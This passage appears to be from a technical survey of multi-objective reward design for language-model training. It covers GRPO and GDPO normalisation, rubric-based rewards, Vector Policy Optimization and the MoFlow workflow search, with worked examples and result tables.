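GRPO can also magnify an objective that the designer meant to be minor. Suppose all four attempts fail the main task and earn 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for tidiness. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are the same as if they had earned 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the small weight has no effect. GDPO avoids this within a prompt by applying the weights after it normalises each reward.

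### Rubrics and how to combine their items

Some qualities of a reply, such as whether medical advice is complete, have no automatic test. Designers increasingly score them with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. Their simplest reward is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a named pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

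With one criterion of each kind, a reply that meets everything except the essential criterion scores 0.66. A reply that falls into the pitfall but meets the rest scores 0.69, and a blank reply scores 0.31 for avoiding the pitfall. As is usual with a weighted sum, enough minor merits can make up for a serious fault. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives undesirable properties negative weights and then rewards their absence, allows the same trade-off.

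Other designs limit this compensation. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses one weight for hard rules and another for general principles. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, lets a confirmed pitfall cancel the credit for the answer and every other criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) keeps a sum but limits each criterion's score to its typical range in the current group of attempts, which removes extreme differences on any one criterion. It also warns that replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities changes little, because confident judgements are already close to 0 or 1.

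Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This did better overall than the fixed weights, which they found easier to interpret but brittle. On 1,000 held-out medical conversations from HealthBench, a model trained on these single marks scored 35.9 per cent. Training on a judge's marks without a rubric gave 23.9 per cent, or 31.7 per cent if the judge saw a reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8 per cent, and rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to depend on the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

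All these scores are for single replies. For an agent, the designer must also decide whether to judge each step or the finished run. A veto on the finished run is a non-linear utility of that run (ESR). Once an agent triggers the veto by breaking a rule, nothing it does afterwards changes its score, so training doesn't reward it for limiting the damage.

### From single replies to long runs

Designers already use these methods to train agents. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, trains a search agent with GDPO. But methods that work on single replies may not work over many steps. In its standard form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so if an agent takes 49 sensible steps and a disastrous one, training discourages all 50 equally.

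In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised the smaller model's accuracy on the benchmark's live requests from 50.6 to 55.4 per cent, but on tasks with several turns only from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. The larger model's accuracy on those tasks rose from 3.1 to 4.6 per cent. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how today's large models would perform, but the experiment doesn't show that balancing rewards better in one reply leads to a better balance over a long task.

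Rewarding each step can introduce new problems. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an extra reward at each step for improving a prediction score. After normalisation, these rewards dominated the advantages, although they look safe because they add up to only the difference between a run's last score and its first. Training collapsed at all three reward coefficients tested, across a tenfold range, because normalisation divided out the coefficient.

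*RAGEN-2* (2026), also about training agents, finds that when all the attempts at a prompt score nearly alike, normalising the scores by their spread magnifies noise. It derives a lower bound for an update's error, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Normalising each objective separately may make the problem worse for an objective on which the attempts barely differ.

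### Training a model to offer several trade-offs

A model trained on one weighted sum of rewards gives all its users the same balance between objectives. Around 2023, researchers tried to avoid this by training a separate copy of a model on each reward and averaging the copies' parameters in proportion to the weight the user gives each reward. Merging provides many trade-offs without further training, but the averaged model is not guaranteed to behave like a compromise between the originals.

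*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write several different answers to a prompt. The model writes three answers in a row, so it can see the earlier ones when it writes the next. VPO gives each answer a vector of rewards and draws many random sets of weights for combining them. For each set of weights, it finds the highest weighted score among the three answers. The average of these highest scores is the reward for all three answers together.

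Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored on two objectives. If both answers earn (9, 1), the set's best weighted score averages 5 over all possible weights. If one earns (9, 1) and the other (1, 9), the average rises to 7, because whichever objective gets more weight has a good answer. Adding a third answer worth (4, 4) wouldn't raise the average, since it is never the best under any weights. VPO therefore misses compromise answers of this kind, as a convex coverage set does.

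The experiments tested whether this variety helps when a program scores many answers by a fixed weighted sum and picks the best one. The GRPO baseline trained the model directly on that sum. A stronger baseline trained it to maximize the best score among several answers, also with fixed weights.

| Task | Untrained, best of 30 | GRPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 | Rival, best of 30 | VPO, best of 3 | VPO, best of 30 |
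|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.423 | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.512 | 0.593 |
| Chain of deductions | 0.153 | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.213 | 0.279 |
| Tool calls | 0.123 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.897 | 0.952 |

VPO was the best trained method on three tasks and almost level on the fourth when there were 30 answers to choose from, but another method beat it on every task when there were only three. In the maze, the untrained model's best of 30 beat every trained model, which suggests that training removed more useful variety there than VPO preserved. On reading comprehension, GRPO and GDPO with three times as many attempts in training scored 0.763 and 0.765 for the best of three, against 0.779 for VPO in the same comparison, so neither better normalisation nor more attempts explained VPO's lead there.

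VPO doesn't help when the objectives nearly always agree. On a set of general requests scored for five closely correlated qualities, it did no better than ordinary methods and sometimes did worse. Its first answer is also somewhat less accurate, so it suits systems that can generate many candidates and check them. An agent that sends emails or deletes files usually can't make 30 attempts and keep the best one. Even the maze test had the model write a whole route in one reply, without seeing the result of each move.

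### Searching for a workflow

*MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for a good workflow, which is a fixed procedure made of model calls and other operations, such as "write a program, run its tests, revise it twice". It treats building a workflow as a multi-objective Markov decision process in which each state is an unfinished workflow and each action is an edit. The reward vector comes only at the end and covers five objectives: accuracy, tokens used, latency, robustness to rewording, and consistency across repeated runs. Giving the reward only at the end avoids the problem of non-additive criteria, because latency, which counts parallel calls as one, does not have to be a sum over edits.

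One round of the search works as follows:

1. MoFlow draws random weights for the five objectives and starts from an empty workflow.
2. A language model proposes up to four edits. It can add an operation, wrap one in a loop or in parallel branches, or declare the workflow finished. The search picks an edit that looks good for the current weights or that it has rarely tried.
3. The language model turns that edit into one of up to three concrete versions, for example by giving the new operation the role of "code verifier". MoFlow repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a finished workflow or an unfinished one that is new to the tree.
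4. It runs a finished workflow to measure all five objectives. For an unfinished one, a value model predicts accuracy, robustness and consistency from the structure of the workflow. If the value model is too uncertain, MoFlow completes the workflow in three ways, runs them and keeps the undominated results.
5. It passes the results back to the root. Every node stores a set of trade-offs, much as in convex hull value iteration, and discards those that others dominate.

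When a user later supplies weights, MoFlow follows the best stored edits from the root without new model calls. Lu and colleagues also tried building a small tree for each question as it arrived. The resulting workflows used up to 11.6 times as many tokens and overfitted the search examples, so the main version of MoFlow searches before deployment.

The tests compared MoFlow with six other workflow generators on six benchmarks, using eleven sets of weights that ranged from all the weight on one objective to equal weight on each. The other generators could run again for each set, while MoFlow had to cover all eleven with one search done without using those weights. The online version of MoFlow runs workflows during its search, while the offline version relies on a value model trained on earlier runs. The table gives the hypervolume on held-out problems.

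| Benchmark | Best competitor | MoFlow, online | MoFlow, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 29.85 | 31.39 | 33.02 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 21.87 | 21.69 | 21.85 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 27.71 | 34.92 | 35.14 |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software repairs) | 7.30 | 7.54 | 6.89 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 20.17 | 18.42 | 20.39 |
| HotpotQA-Hard (questions across documents) | 30.35 | 30.14 | 29.27 |
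| Average, with the best single competitor | 21.66 | 24.02 | 24.43 |

The averages are 10.9 and 12.8 per cent above the best competitor's. Most of this gain comes from MBPP. Without it, the lead over the best remaining competitor falls to 1.8 per cent online and 3.9 per cent offline. Each search used one random seed and each held-out set had only 20 or 50 problems, so differences of that size could be due to chance. On AIME, MoFlow came second with each of three other language models, behind a different competitor each time.

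The hypervolumes also barely reflect savings in money. The reference point allows 300,000 tokens per problem, but on every benchmark except SWE-Bench the workflows averaged fewer than 6,000. Halving the tokens used by a 5,600-token workflow would increase its hypervolume by only about 1 per cent. The consistency score depends only on how much accuracy varies between runs, so a workflow that always fails is perfectly consistent. Such a workflow adds nothing to the hypervolume, which requires some accuracy, but a user who puts all her weight on consistency could receive it.

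### Optimism, linear preferences and the cost of data

When the language model can carry out the same edit in several ways, MoFlow keeps every trade-off that at least one version achieves. This is faster than the exact method, which averages over the versions in proportion to their probability, but it is too optimistic. Suppose one edit leads with equal probability to a workflow with an accuracy of 0.9 or to one with 0.5, and another edit always leads to one with 0.8. If only accuracy matters, the first edit is worth 0.7 on average, but MoFlow values it at 0.9 and ranks it above the second.

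Lu and colleagues accept this bias because it affects only which workflow MoFlow chooses, and they ran every workflow whose results they report. The bias matters when an edit has several versions, because MoFlow then samples one at random during the lookup. A designer could avoid that by picking from the finished workflows that the search has run, since a workflow can be saved and reused. But the best of those workflows will rank highly partly because of luck on the 10 or 20 problems used in the search. On five of the benchmarks, hypervolume on new problems was between 66 and 93 per cent of its value on the search problems. On GPQA-Diamond it nearly doubled, because the search problems happened to be harder.

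MoFlow's restriction to linear preferences affects how its search tree is used more than what the tree can store. MoFlow discards only dominated trade-offs, so a node can store a balanced one like (4, 4) alongside (9, 1) and (1, 9). But both the search and the lookup rank workflows by a weighted sum, using random weights in the search and the user's weights in the lookup. No weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first, so the search has little reason to look for such a workflow and the lookup will never return it. A user who requires a minimum accuracy would have to inspect the stored workflows herself.

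Running workflows to gather data takes many tokens. An online search used between 116 and 597 million tokens, nearly all of them for this, while a competitor needed between 5.6 and 28.7 million for each set of weights. A user who already knows her weights would therefore use fewer tokens with a competitor. The offline version searched with only about three million tokens, but its value model was trained on 801 workflows run during the online searches on the same six benchmarks, and those searches used about 1.3 billion tokens. The results don't show how well that value model would work on a new task.

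They also contain little evidence about long tasks. On five of the six benchmarks, the workflows that MoFlow returned averaged fewer than two model calls in sequence. On SWE-Bench they averaged 6.5, and MoFlow's online version led by 3 per cent while its offline version trailed three competitors.

### Stating the trade-off in the instructions

The easiest way to set a balance between objectives is to write it as an instruction, such as "spend no more than ten dollars, and never edit files outside this folder", because this doesn't require retraining a model or building a search tree. But the agent has to apply the instruction at every step, and to respect a budget it also has to keep track of its spending. That running total serves the same purpose as the accumulated rewards in an augmented state.

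Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a model with GRPO on mazes and included the four objectives' weights in its input. The model's best of three answers scored 0.205 whether it received the standard weights or random ones, and its best of six scored the same. It had learned to ignore the weights and give nearly identical answers. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.432 on the same mazes, so this training run had also failed in other ways. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore stated weights, but not how often this happens or whether a large model would do the same with a plainly worded priority.

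Small error rates can matter a great deal in long tasks. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of following an instruction at each step, and its lapses are independent, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10 steps without a lapse but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100. With three such instructions, the chance of following all of them for 100 steps falls to 5 per cent. Real lapses are probably not independent, and an agent may notice and correct some of them, so measuring the true rates requires tests on long tasks.

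None of the experiments described here gave an agent a written budget or order of priorities and measured how often it complied as the task grew longer or the constraints more numerous. A convincing test would change only the stated trade-off at each task length and check whether the agent's resource use and results shift as intended. Until a model passes such a test, designers can enforce some limits with a simple external program. The program can count tokens and stop the agent at the budget, or block changes outside a folder, but it can't make the agent use the budget wisely.
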